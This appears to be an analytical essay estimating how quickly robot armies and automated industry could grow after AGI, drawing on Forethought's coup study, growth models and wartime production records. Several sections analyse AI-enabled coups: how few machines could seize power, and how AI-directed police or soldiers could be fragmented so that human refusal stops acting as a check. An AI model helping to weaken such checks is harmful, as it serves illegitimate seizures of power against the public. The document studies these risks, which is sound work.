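The study's own figures can be used to check the claim about thinking. The equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers do all the world's research and development, so a decade of their work comes to 200 million person-years. To match that in six months, a project would need the equivalent of 400 million workers. Forethought estimates that one project could have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion, after allowing for the longer hours that AI can work. The top of that range is more than enough, but the bottom is 80 times too small. Military research is only part of the total, so matching it would take fewer workers. If it were a twentieth, 20 million would be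 enough, which is still four times the bottom of the range. Forethought thinks the upper end is more plausible, and in that case the claim holds comfortably.

But a decade's worth of thinking doesn't produce test flights, machine tools or finished parts, and good planning can shorten the physical steps only so far, as with converting car factories. In the study's fast build-up, AI therefore does the physical work as well as the research. This assumes that capable robots are already available to staff the factories, so the argument is partly circular as an estimate of when robot forces could first exist. It works better as an account of how fast a force could grow afterwards, which two of the study's three authors have examined in a separate model of doubling times.

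Davidson gave 80,000 Hours a more specific figure for the factory stage. He imagined a company using superhuman AI to expand into materials, construction, energy, electronics and robotics until it controlled a very large industrial base. It might then be able to switch production to military technology "within a few months". The six months of building in *AI 2027* are about as long, but they begin with human-built car factories, whereas Davidson's few months begin after what he called a much more prolonged period of industrial growth. If that growth took three years and the switch took three months, the whole process would take three and a quarter years.

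Davidson also described a faster possibility, in which a few highly automated factories produce a small but very advanced force without the long expansion. This would require AI to improve very rapidly, going "within a couple of years" from being no help in developing weapons to hundreds of millions of AIs as good as human experts. He said such a change would be unprecedented. He told AXRP that a build-up from so little physical infrastructure relies heavily on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. A lag of only months is therefore unlikely if superintelligence does not quickly follow AGI.

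Fast research could even slow fielding. An army that receives a better design every few months has more to test and a good reason to wait for the next one. This might matter quite a lot in peacetime, but an army that expected to fight within the year would presumably field whatever was available.

### Thousands of machines or millions

*AI 2027* and most economic forecasts discuss millions of robots. Forethought's threshold is far lower, at a few battalions, and some of its historical examples involve even smaller forces. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. When Wiblin asked Davidson in an 80,000 Hours interview for the minimum number of machines, Davidson said "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones".

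The world already makes well over 10 million drones a year, based on Denain and Rivière's figures, so 10,000 is less than a day's output. Those drones can't form the force Davidson had in mind, which AI could direct with great skill and without human operators. The time needed to make them capable of this, and to put them under someone's control, would account for nearly the whole lag. A forecast of this date could therefore be right even if its assumptions about car plants and gearboxes were badly wrong.

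However, the low threshold depends on the rest of the army doing nothing, and the reason soldiers have done nothing in past coups may not apply to machines. AXRP host Daniel Filan asked how a third of an army could prevail when two-thirds opposed it. Davidson cited Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers try to end up on the winning side in a crisis because they don't want to kill their comrades. A coup therefore succeeds when most of them expect it to. A small group can win even if most of the army dislikes it, as long as the majority doesn't know its own strength. Davidson agreed that the one-third would lose if the two-thirds all knew they were united.

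On this account, sixty troops were enough in Dahomey because of what other soldiers believed about the army they all belonged to. A few thousand robots would be in a different position, because human soldiers needn't hesitate to fire on machines as they would on colleagues. Seeing a robot unit move is also poor evidence that other human soldiers support the coup, and might even unite them against it. Past coups also took place mostly outside mature democracies. In the United States, Davidson told AXRP, military personnel are strongly committed to the constitution and expect the same of one another.

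A few thousand machines could still be enough for a coup in some circumstances. Machines don't desert or lose their nerve, and soldiers who knew this would expect a harder fight. If the robots belonged to the regular armed forces and took orders from a head of state, many officers might be unsure which side was lawful, and such uncertainty has kept armies in their barracks before. But the historical record isn't strong evidence that so few machines would be enough, since every case in it involved people on both sides.

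Davidson also suggested on AXRP that a tenth of an automated force might be enough if the other nine-tenths defaulted to inaction in a crisis. This presupposes that the military has already automated the other nine-tenths. In a force the size of America's, a tenth would be about 130,000 of 1.3 million machines. It would also take about 130,000 robots to match a human army of that size if the army fought and each robot were worth ten soldiers.

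The table shows how long the armed forces would take to accumulate each number of robots if they received one in twenty of those produced and output stayed constant. The first rate is Denain and Rivière's forecast for humanoids at the end of 2027, and the second is the rate *AI 2027* reaches at the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Machines | At 200,000 robots a year | At a million robots a month |
|---|---|---|---|
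| A few battalions | 2,500 | 3 months | Under 2 days |
| Davidson's low figure | 10,000 | 1 year | 6 days |
| A tenth of US active-duty strength | 130,000 | 13 years | 11 weeks |
| All of US active-duty strength | 1.3 million | 130 years | 26 months |

Even the slower rate would be enough for the first two rows, and the robot industry could be close to that rate before AGI arrives. The last two rows require the enormous growth in production that economists and engineers argue about. Whether human soldiers would stand aside could affect the date more than most assumptions about manufacturing do. Going from 10,000 machines to 1.3 million takes about seven doublings, so the answer could move the date by seven years if the stock doubled every year, or by three and a half if it doubled every six months.

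Keeping control of a country would also take more machines than seizing it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if a government had automated only its military, a coup in the United States would still cause an uproar and bring the country to a halt. Automating the wider economy would weaken that resistance, since machines could replace people who refused to work. He also imagined a million drones following individuals around to make sure they did their jobs. These would in effect be a police force, a hundred times the size of his smallest coup force. If factories made a million robots a month and one in twenty went to the government, it would take 20 months to acquire a million. This assumes there is no law keeping military machines out of domestic use, which Forethought proposes introducing.

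## Growth models of robots building robots

A coup might need only a few thousand machines, but matching a great power's army takes more than a million. How soon that many could exist depends on how fast robots can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's coup study, modelled this growth a month later in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The *AI 2027* team broadly accepts their model. They called the paper a rough research note and warned that they had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

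Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth into three stages. At first, people following AI instructions do the physical work and raise output, perhaps tenfold. Robots then take over that work, including making robots, and double in number about once a year. Eventually very small machines do the building, and these could double in days or weeks. The copying would happen across many factories that make parts for one another's machines, and no single robot would need to copy itself. "Robot" here means any machine that does physical work, so a doubling of robots in this model is mostly a doubling of industrial equipment.

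### Where the one year comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time using two methods. Both methods assume today's machines and cheap, plentiful AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate compares US manufacturers' annual output with the value of their physical capital, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment. In 2022, they produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. (The note prints both figures as billions, but this error doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output were new capital, manufacturers would take about 2.1 years to reproduce the original $5.4 trillion.

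The calculation leaves out construction time, which is often more than a year for complex factories, and wages, which are very roughly half the cost. Davidson and Hadshar think the construction delay is small, because ambitious companies have built very large factories in under a year. They also expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh the cost of robot labour. They then suppose that superhuman AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

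So the step from two years to one depends mostly on better management. The two-year starting figure is a little too long, because new machines can begin producing before then. Capital that grows continuously at 48% a year (2.6 divided by 5.4) doubles in about 17 months. If 8% of the equipment wore out each year, the doubling time would be 21 months.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of a second one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, with expert direction, might be twice as productive as the average worker, so its labour would be worth $240,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot costs $100,000, from a range of $30,000 to $150,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. At $30,000 it would take six weeks, and at $150,000 it would take seven and a half months.

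Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner expects to use for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, each year's production would have to cover the cost of the whole factory, or ten times as much. Doubling in five months would also require building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the pay of human engineers and managers, which might be half the cost of a robot, lowers it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar give this estimate less weight, understandably, since it combines several large corrections that are little more than round numbers.

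The note's summary gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends by suggesting "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of factory robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high. One year is probably the fast end of what Davidson and Hadshar think likely with present technology.

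Both estimates also assume that the robots do nothing except make more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged this in the comments under *The Industrial Explosion* on the online forum LessWrong. People now reinvest only about 20% of what they produce and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five years instead of one.

A robot soldier counts as consumption in this sense, because guarding a base doesn't build anything. Giving an army one robot in twenty would add less than three weeks to a 12-month doubling time, but giving it half of the robots would lengthen the doubling time to two years.

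### A check against the whole supply chain

Davidson and Hadshar's ratio covers only manufacturing, but factories can't keep doubling unless mines, power stations and railways grow too. Binder's essay, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, avoids this problem by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

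Binder gives the details in a series of technical posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). The table converts growth rates from the series into doubling times.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as much as it is now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with equipment running at emergency levels | 0.79 | 11 months |
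| The same, with six months' delay for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 0.63 | 13 months |

The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is encouraging, but the results are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of factories with their output. By Binder's figures, robots cost little compared with buildings, machinery and power stations. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive therefore lengthens the doubling time only to just over two years, even if equipment is used no harder than today. Giving up fossil fuels has a similar effect, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more capital. If only half of output is reinvested, the doubling time is 20 months.

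One reader of the technical posts asked why anyone would want so much output, since people can't buy a new car every other day. Another answered that whoever controls the machines might use them for an arms race, which has no natural limit on spending. If so, an arms race would drive both the fastest growth and the largest robot armies.

Another reader thought advanced computer chips might be the main obstacle, perhaps to the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that companies could make up for slow construction by starting more plants, but admitted not having examined the question in detail. A model that groups chips or the gearboxes in robots' joints with other products could easily miss a shortage of either.

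### How growth could speed up

If the machines never improved, they would keep doubling at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect them to improve according to Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output (the total number ever made) doubles. When robots and their factories cost half as much, the same stock of machines can make twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles.

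No trustworthy cost record exists for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar gathered figures from other industries.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gives no raw data | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Economy as a whole | 3 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
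| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. That means costs fall by between 50% and 13% each time the number of robots doubles. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy measure research spending, so using them for robots also requires assuming that research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does.

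The range of one to five also leaves out the technologies in the table whose costs fall most slowly. A robot economy needs power stations and chemical plants as well as robots, and Davidson and Hadshar admit that one type of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back the rest.

A simple sum shows how much the range matters. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, and the doubling time halves after every *n* doublings. The first *n* doublings take *n* years, the next *n* take half as long, and so on, so the total time, *n* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), approaches 2*n* years. Growth in the model becomes infinitely fast at that point, so some physical limit must slow real growth before then.

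| Doublings before the doubling time halves (*n*) | Years to extreme speeds | Years from 10,000 robots to 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4¾ |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| No improvement | Never | 7 |

The last column shows the same calculation for the seven doublings from Davidson's smallest coup force to an army the size of America's. With slow learning, better technology shortens the time only from seven years to six, because most of the growth happens before the technology has improved much.

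The totals are also proportional to the first doubling time. They would run from 4 to 20 years if it were two years, and from 10 to 50 if it were five years because people kept consuming most of what they produced. The sum is slightly pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that costs would fall in sudden steps rather than gradually. If the doubling time shrank slightly with every doubling, extreme speeds would arrive after about five years for *n* = 3 and eight for *n* = 5.

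Construction time is a more serious problem for the sum. Binder works through a toy example in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to build and start working, so the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*e^(−*gL*). If *a* is 2 and there is no delay, capital doubles every four months. A six-month delay stretches that to about seven months. If costs then halve three times, *a* rises to 16. Under Davidson and Hadshar's rule, the doubling time should fall eightfold, to less than a month, but with the delay it falls only to about two and a half months. Doubling in days or weeks requires machines that are faster to build as well as cheaper.

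A slow step in the supply chain doesn't by itself set a minimum doubling time. One LessWrong commenter noted that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to explore and assess, then more than four years to plan and build. Davidson and Hadshar replied that if construction took three years and robots doubled annually, planners could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That works if someone has already found the deposits and will pay for mines long before the economy needs them.

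Binder expects some acceleration even without new inventions. Robots don't need offices. A fast-growing economy also gains little from machines that last 30 years, so it could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, since robot labour would cost about 8% of present wages. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

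### Would superintelligence learn faster?

The researcher Carl Shulman made an earlier version of the argument for acceleration in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. On computing power, he argued that each doubling should take less time than the last unless another input became a bottleneck.

Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, put several objections to Shulman, including one about the speed of doubling. Part of Shulman's case was that the world has millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, and AI could provide the equivalent of billions or trillions. This differs from Wright's law because so many researchers might improve a robot's design before factories had built many copies.

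A reader raised a similar question in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*. The reader expected events to unfold much as in *AI 2027* and thought Davidson and Hadshar's version was perhaps two to four times slower. The reader argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot built, so it would need fewer doublings to halve a cost. Davidson and Hadshar replied that this would produce a one-time jump. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much per robot, the doubling time might fall to a month when there were 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but costs would then keep falling at the usual rate.

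Even a single jump would greatly affect the early dates. Learning ten times as much is equivalent to 3.3 extra doublings of experience. In the worked example, that would shorten the first doubling from 12 months to about 7.5 months if *n* is 5, 5.5 months if *n* is 3, and just over 1 month if *n* is 1.

The reader wasn't satisfied and gave the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers can calculate the loads and build one that holds at the first attempt, while people without that knowledge might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson and Hadshar granted that a superintelligence might find new ways of doing research that gave it an advantage of perhaps ten thousand to one, and that the gain could arrive gradually and look like a permanently steeper curve. Neither side had evidence from anything smarter than people, so past cost curves can't settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters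 less to someone who, like Binder, assumes AGI without superintelligence.

### Days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar's fastest doubling times are based on biology. Small things have more surface for their volume, so they can take in material faster, and small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in about a day in ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. If engineers could make tiny machines that reproduced this quickly and could also build larger machines, the physical economy might grow at a similar rate.

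Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how many robots there could be before growth reached the Earth's limits. If robots could run on 100 watts each, as the human body does, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would power 100 trillion of them. That is about a billion times the number of humanoids ever made, which was below 100,000 when they wrote. Extending the cost curves that far gives doubling times of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and less than a second on the most aggressive. No factory will copy itself in under a second, so the last result mainly shows how unreliable the curves become when extended this far.

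Davidson and Hadshar had called days or weeks an "upper bound" on the speed, but withdrew the phrase after a commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. They agreed that engineers might do better than biology, but said engineers might also do worse, because rebuilding an economy is a task fruit flies don't face.

Energy could limit growth to a slower rate. According to another commenter, a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and a wind turbine about half a year, so a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself in less than a year. Others replied that fusion might replace solar power and that the limit applies only to present technology. For comparison, duckweed, a floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in a few days.

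But as a later commenter explained, plants like duckweed take carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, while industry has to crush and melt rock, which uses far more energy per kilogram. Energy could well slow the first few doublings, before anyone has invented something better than today's panels, though it doesn't permanently limit how fast robots can double. Those early doublings are the ones that matter for an army, because a force of 1.3 million robots is tiny beside 100 trillion and could exist long before robots double weekly, if they ever do.

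### Before and after the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar's yearly doublings begin only when robots can replace human workers. They expect this to happen after AI masters cognitive work, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them is expensive to collect, but they don't estimate how long after. A three-year gap would move every date in the worked example three years further from AGI.

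They also leave out the time needed to build the first factories. Binder covers this stage in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, starting with a simple model in which investors divert part of the ordinary economy's output to a new, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it produces. If they divert 13% of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The whole economy can therefore take five to twelve years to double even if the automated sector doubles every year.

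Binder's four-year estimate for the first doubling of electricity comes from a fuller model, which tracks 71 sectors and doesn't let consumption fall. In most plausible versions the doubling takes four to five years, rising to nearly seven if construction is slow and people save little. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for their parts saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

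Robot numbers grow much faster than the economy in these years, passing 20 million around the fourth year after full automation. They start at 100,000, so they double nearly eight times, about every six months on average. If an army received one robot in twenty, it would have a million by then and would match the size of America's active-duty force about five months later. The estimate assumes that investment starts immediately and that any robot can serve as a soldier.

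The robot workforce of an automated economy probably won't serve as an army or police force. Binder describes it as mostly robotic arms on factory floors, driverless excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. Few of these could hold a position or search a house. The AI Frontiers essay argues that an automated economy would outproduce its rivals in every weapon from shells to drones, and that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. This is a good argument about the quantity of weapons, but it omits the time needed to design, test and accept machines that could replace infantry.

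Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill went further in Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discussed the case for weekly doublings, and why a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's might have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long an economy growing at 2.3% a year takes to double. An economy that doubles by copying its existing factories gets twice as many of today's weapons, but would still have to invent better ones. They also considered whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

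A reader who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had given little reason to expect one. Binder would presumably reply that some country would always go ahead with one.

A government that wanted a large robot army would have a reason to wait before building it. Binder's transition model relies on the turnpike theorem. Under this theorem, the quickest way to produce whatever a planner finally wants, over a long enough period, is to expand the fastest-growing industries first and switch to the final product near the end. For an army, this would mean assigning almost every robot to factories or building sites for several years, then switching rapidly to weapons. A government that feared an attack next month couldn't safely follow this plan.

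## AI-directed human labour before the robots arrive

The yearly doublings in the growth models begin only once robots can replace human workers. Until then, AI may be able to design a factory and schedule every delivery to the site, but people still have to do the physical work, such as pouring concrete. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar call this stage AI-directed human labour. They expect it to come before robot-run factories because it needs no advance in robotics.

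They imagine manual workers carrying phones or other sensors so that AI can watch and advise each person as they work. AI would also redesign how whole factories run, and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone involved. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers build the factories this way, partly using augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which overlay instructions on what the wearer sees. The AI explains every detail because its designs are generations ahead of anything the workers know. Very high salaries and a share in the business attract the workers.

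### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could multiply physical output by about ten. Workers would become about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times better, and there would be about twice as many manual workers. These factors multiply to 12, but they are too rough for the difference to matter. Davidson and Hadshar don't say how many years the gains would take, but they expect them sooner than the first millions of humanoid robots. They also warn that regulation and limits on people's ability to adapt could slow progress.

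The figure for workers comes from two studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. Workers three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 740 on a bell curve, produce 1.6 times the mean in one study and 1.9 times in the other. Firms vary more than workers, and a firm two standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 44, is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations for firms instead of three because AI couldn't quickly give a company better equipment. They cite no study for the doubling in the number of manual workers. They assume that people who used to do cognitive work take up manual jobs.

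These spreads show how good the best workers and firms are, but not how much of the gap advice could close. An outstanding bricklayer may be stronger than the others, and an outstanding firm may have newer machines. Experiments that gave firms or workers better advice are more informative, and most of them found much smaller gains.

### Could AI make organisations three times better?

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter*, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Productivity rose 17% in the first year compared with the control plants. According to the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy*, the consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at both groups of plants, then four months helping the treated ones. Eight or nine years later, the gain in labour productivity was about 35%.

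The US government tried something similar on a much larger scale during the Second World War. Its Training Within Industry programme taught managers at around 11,000 war contractors how to instruct workers, assign tasks and improve production methods. *Creating the “American Way” of Business* (Giorcelli, 2024) reports that productivity at the trained firms rose 6% in the year after training and 27% within ten years.

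AI could well do better than either programme. The Indian firms hadn't adopted profitable practices mainly because they lacked information, which AI could supply cheaply. Some of the gains also faded for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI manager. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Management Interventions Last* that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time.

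Still, running an organisation three times better means a 200% gain, nearly six times the long-run gain in India, and AI would have to achieve it much sooner. The Indian firms also started out badly managed, so a well-run car plant probably has less to gain.

### Trials of guidance for workers

The best result for guided manual work comes close to the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar assume. Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*, asked 34 laboratory staff to tighten screws in a set order. Each person did the job once with paper instructions and once with an AR headset linked to the wrench. They averaged 10 minutes 23 seconds with paper and 5 minutes 39 seconds with the headset, about 1.8 times as fast. With paper, 68% made at least one mistake, and with the headset nobody did.

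Some of that advantage came from automation rather than guidance. The linked wrench set its own force and the headset wrote the report, while people using paper did both by hand. Fau and colleagues also excluded data from times when the software crashed or the headset shifted badly, though such delays would add to working time on a real production line.

Guidance also seems to help beginners most. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) reports that people in a trial prepared instruments for simulated operations faster with AR than with a paper manual, but the benefit went mainly to those who had used the instruments fewer than four times. Someone who fits the same part all day would pass that point within the first hour. Building an unfamiliar factory is a more promising use, because many of the jobs are new to everyone on the site. AI direction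 may therefore speed up the construction of robot factories more than the work inside them.

Chinichian and Palm's review, *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), found that AR guidance reduced errors and sped up assembly and maintenance in many controlled studies. Most were small laboratory studies, however, and few measured the output of a whole production line. Large deployments remain rare, partly because headsets lose track of where they are. In one test over an area of about 1,600 square metres, the average position error was about 17 metres, enough to put an arrow on the wrong machine. Spoken instructions over a phone would avoid this problem but lose much of what made the headset useful for tightening screws.

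AI advice was tested in a larger workplace study at a call centre, where the work isn't manual but the measurements are good. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied 147 staff at a European financial company. Trainers used to pick three calls per person to review, but then began receiving an AI analysis of every call. Calls became about 10% shorter. The gain was 17% for newer staff and 7% for longer-serving ones. Staff met their trainers only about once a fortnight, so constant advice might have helped more.

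None of these trials tested an AI that plans an entire job and directs a crew through it, which is what Davidson and Hadshar have in mind. Until a trial does, a gain of about 50% per worker seems a reasonable guess, between the call centre's 10% and the headset trial's 84%.

### How fast could office workers retrain?

The wartime record better supports doubling the number of manual workers. In 1941, government classes for new defence workers usually lasted 8 to 12 weeks, according to the Bureau of Employment Security's *Vocational Training For Defense*. That was too short to train a machinist or a ship fitter, so the programme also relied on splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones.

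The industrialist Henry Kaiser's shipyards in Richmond, California, did this extensively. Clay Bedford, who managed them, recalls in Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* that probably 18 to 20 of the 96,000 workers were experienced shipfitters. Some kinds of welding took years to master, so the yards rearranged the work until a few months of training was enough. One crew of riggers was mostly former ballet dancers, who were good at balancing on bulkheads.

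By June 1944, more than 20 million Americans were doing important jobs that were fairly new to them, according to the War Manpower Commission's *Management and Skilled Supervision* (1944). The commission quotes a steel company that cut its training time for crane operators from six weeks to six and a half days after its instructors learned to break the job into steps. A shipyard reported that a crew had shrunk from 85 people to 70 while producing 10% more, or about a third more per person. These are testimonials in an official bulletin, so they are probably among the programme's best results. But the basic course for supervisors lasted only ten hours, and an AI that watched every trainee could offer far more help.

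If enough people wanted manual jobs, lack of skill probably wouldn't prevent the manual workforce from doubling within a year or so, but a shortage of machines for them to use might.

### Time saved before the robots take over

Multiplying the three factors assumes that every new worker has equipment. Giorcelli uses a standard formula without that assumption: *y* = *Ak*^α*l*^(1−α), where *y* is output, *k* is equipment, *l* is labour and *A* is efficiency, which depends on management. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of equipment. Davidson and Hadshar put labour at very roughly half of costs, so α is about 0.5. With the same equipment, tripling *A* and quadrupling *l* (twice as many workers, each twice as productive) multiplies output by 3 × √4, or six. Extra shifts would recover some of the difference between six and 12.

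The table converts such gains into time. Doubling robot output at the start of a scale-up saves the time one later doubling would take, if growth then continues at the same rate. The last two rows use smaller gains of 1.5 times from more productive workers, 1.35 times from better management, as in India, and 2 times from doubling the number of workers.

| Assumptions | Output multiplied by | Time saved if output doubles every year | Time saved if it doubles every six months |
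|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's factors, equipment for everyone | 12 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| The same factors, today's equipment | 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Smaller gains, equipment for everyone | 4 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Smaller gains, today's equipment | 2.3 | 1.2 years | 7 months |

The true saving would be smaller, because the gains would take time to arrive and a shortage of a single part could cancel them. Some forecasts also already include these savings, so subtracting them again would count them twice. In *AI 2027*, much of the fivefold speed-up over wartime conversion comes from AI directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling time also assumes better management, though they considered a sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms too aggressive for that estimate, because new factories are hard to build quickly. Denain and Rivière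 assume ordinary managers, so AI direction could reasonably shorten their forecast timeline.

AI-directed labour could also shorten the lag by letting construction begin before the robots are ready. If robots needed three years after AGI to become dexterous enough for most manual work, people could spend those years building the factories and power stations that the robots would need. Mass production could then start almost as soon as the design was ready.

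Until robots take over the work, though, output depends on people who can strike or leave. Workers building a robot factory would know that its products might replace them, so they would have reason to bargain while they still can. The pay and shares in *AI 2027* are one way to keep them.

Even in wartime, many shipyard workers didn't stay long. When the first of the shipyards in South Portland, Maine, was being built, planners expected to need 10,000 workers, soon raised to 15,000. More than 80,000 people eventually worked at the shipyards, some only briefly, according to the Historical Marker Project's *The Work Force*. Faster training would reduce the working time lost to this turnover. If a crane operator stays for six months, six weeks of training takes up 23% of that time, while six and a half days takes up about 4%. It would also weaken strikes, since an employer could replace most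 strikers within a week or two. Electricians and other workers with scarce skills would keep more of their bargaining power.

### Soldiers and police under AI direction

AI could direct soldiers and police as well as builders, by watching camera feeds, deciding where to send people and telling them what to do when they arrive. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate concerns physical production, so it doesn't apply here. A force like this could exist years before a robot force, because governments already have the cameras, radios and officers it needs.

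A human police force directed by AI could also be much smaller than today's forces. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people, so 100 posts need about 420 officers. If AI watched those 100 places through cameras and kept ten two-person crews on call around the clock, 84 officers could cover them, a fifth as many. If AI direction made every American officer twice as effective, half of the 752,000 officers in the FBI's count could do the present work, and a government that wanted obedience could dismiss the half it trusted least. Officers would be as free to refuse orders as before, but the government would need far fewer of them to agree.

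The arithmetic works only while trouble is rare and scattered. Ten crews can't contain crowds in 30 places on the same evening. An AI-directed force would therefore be most stretched during a mass uprising, when the government would most need it to stay in power.

Directing people from a distance is also difficult. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises a trial that enrolled 35 paramedics and other emergency staff and 11 doctors. In simulated emergencies, staff wore glasses that let doctors elsewhere see the scene and give instructions. The glasses led to fewer communication breakdowns than radio, but longer calls than the phone. The doctors sometimes missed what they needed to see, and the rest of the team at the scene overheard less of the conversation, which made coordination harder. An AI might pay closer attention than a busy doctor, but it would still depend on where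 the camera was pointing, and an officer in a struggle would give it a poor view. Chinichian and Palm add that people wearing headsets tend to miss dangers the display doesn't highlight, especially when they are busy, which is a serious flaw in equipment for soldiers.

Human enforcers can still act as a check, because the person sent to make an arrest can refuse, work slowly, warn the target or talk to a journalist. Davidson told AXRP that the most important factor in a coup is whether soldiers expect their comrades to join in. AI direction could make this hard for them to judge. If each soldier received orders separately through an earpiece, none of them would know how many others had refused, and the AI could move doubters apart before they found one another. But soldiers who live and train together would still talk, and they might realise from a sudden wave of transfers that something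 was wrong.

Kaiser's method of dividing up skilled work could weaken the check further. One officer might close a street, another drive a van and a third compare names with a list, without any of them knowing the operation's purpose. People who would refuse the whole plan might do one harmless-looking piece of it. This would work better for surveillance and selective arrests than for firing on a crowd, where the people shooting can see what they are doing.

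Governments' responses to refusals could also affect how soon robotic police arrive. A government would have less reason to buy robots if AI-directed officers did the same work cheaply and reliably, but it might want them at almost any price if its officers had just refused an order.

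## Wartime conversion and other production surges

American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Forecasters estimating how fast ordinary factories could switch to making robots often start from that record. *AI 2027* does, as does a short estimate Benjamin Todd published three months earlier.

### From 90 million cars to a billion robots

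In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Todd considers what would happen if robots became good enough to replace people in physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg at 1,500 kg each. That weight would equal 1.69 billion humanoids at about 80 kg each. Todd halves this to 0.84 billion to allow for losses in conversion, then rounds it to a billion robots a year, "perhaps in under 5 years".

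Todd also describes a slower path, in which robot makers can't use the car plants and instead double their output every year. They would need 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. At 30% growth a year, which many large companies have sustained, they would need 44 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests. That would shorten the five years to between six months and two and a half years, and the 17 years to between 20 months and eight and a half years.

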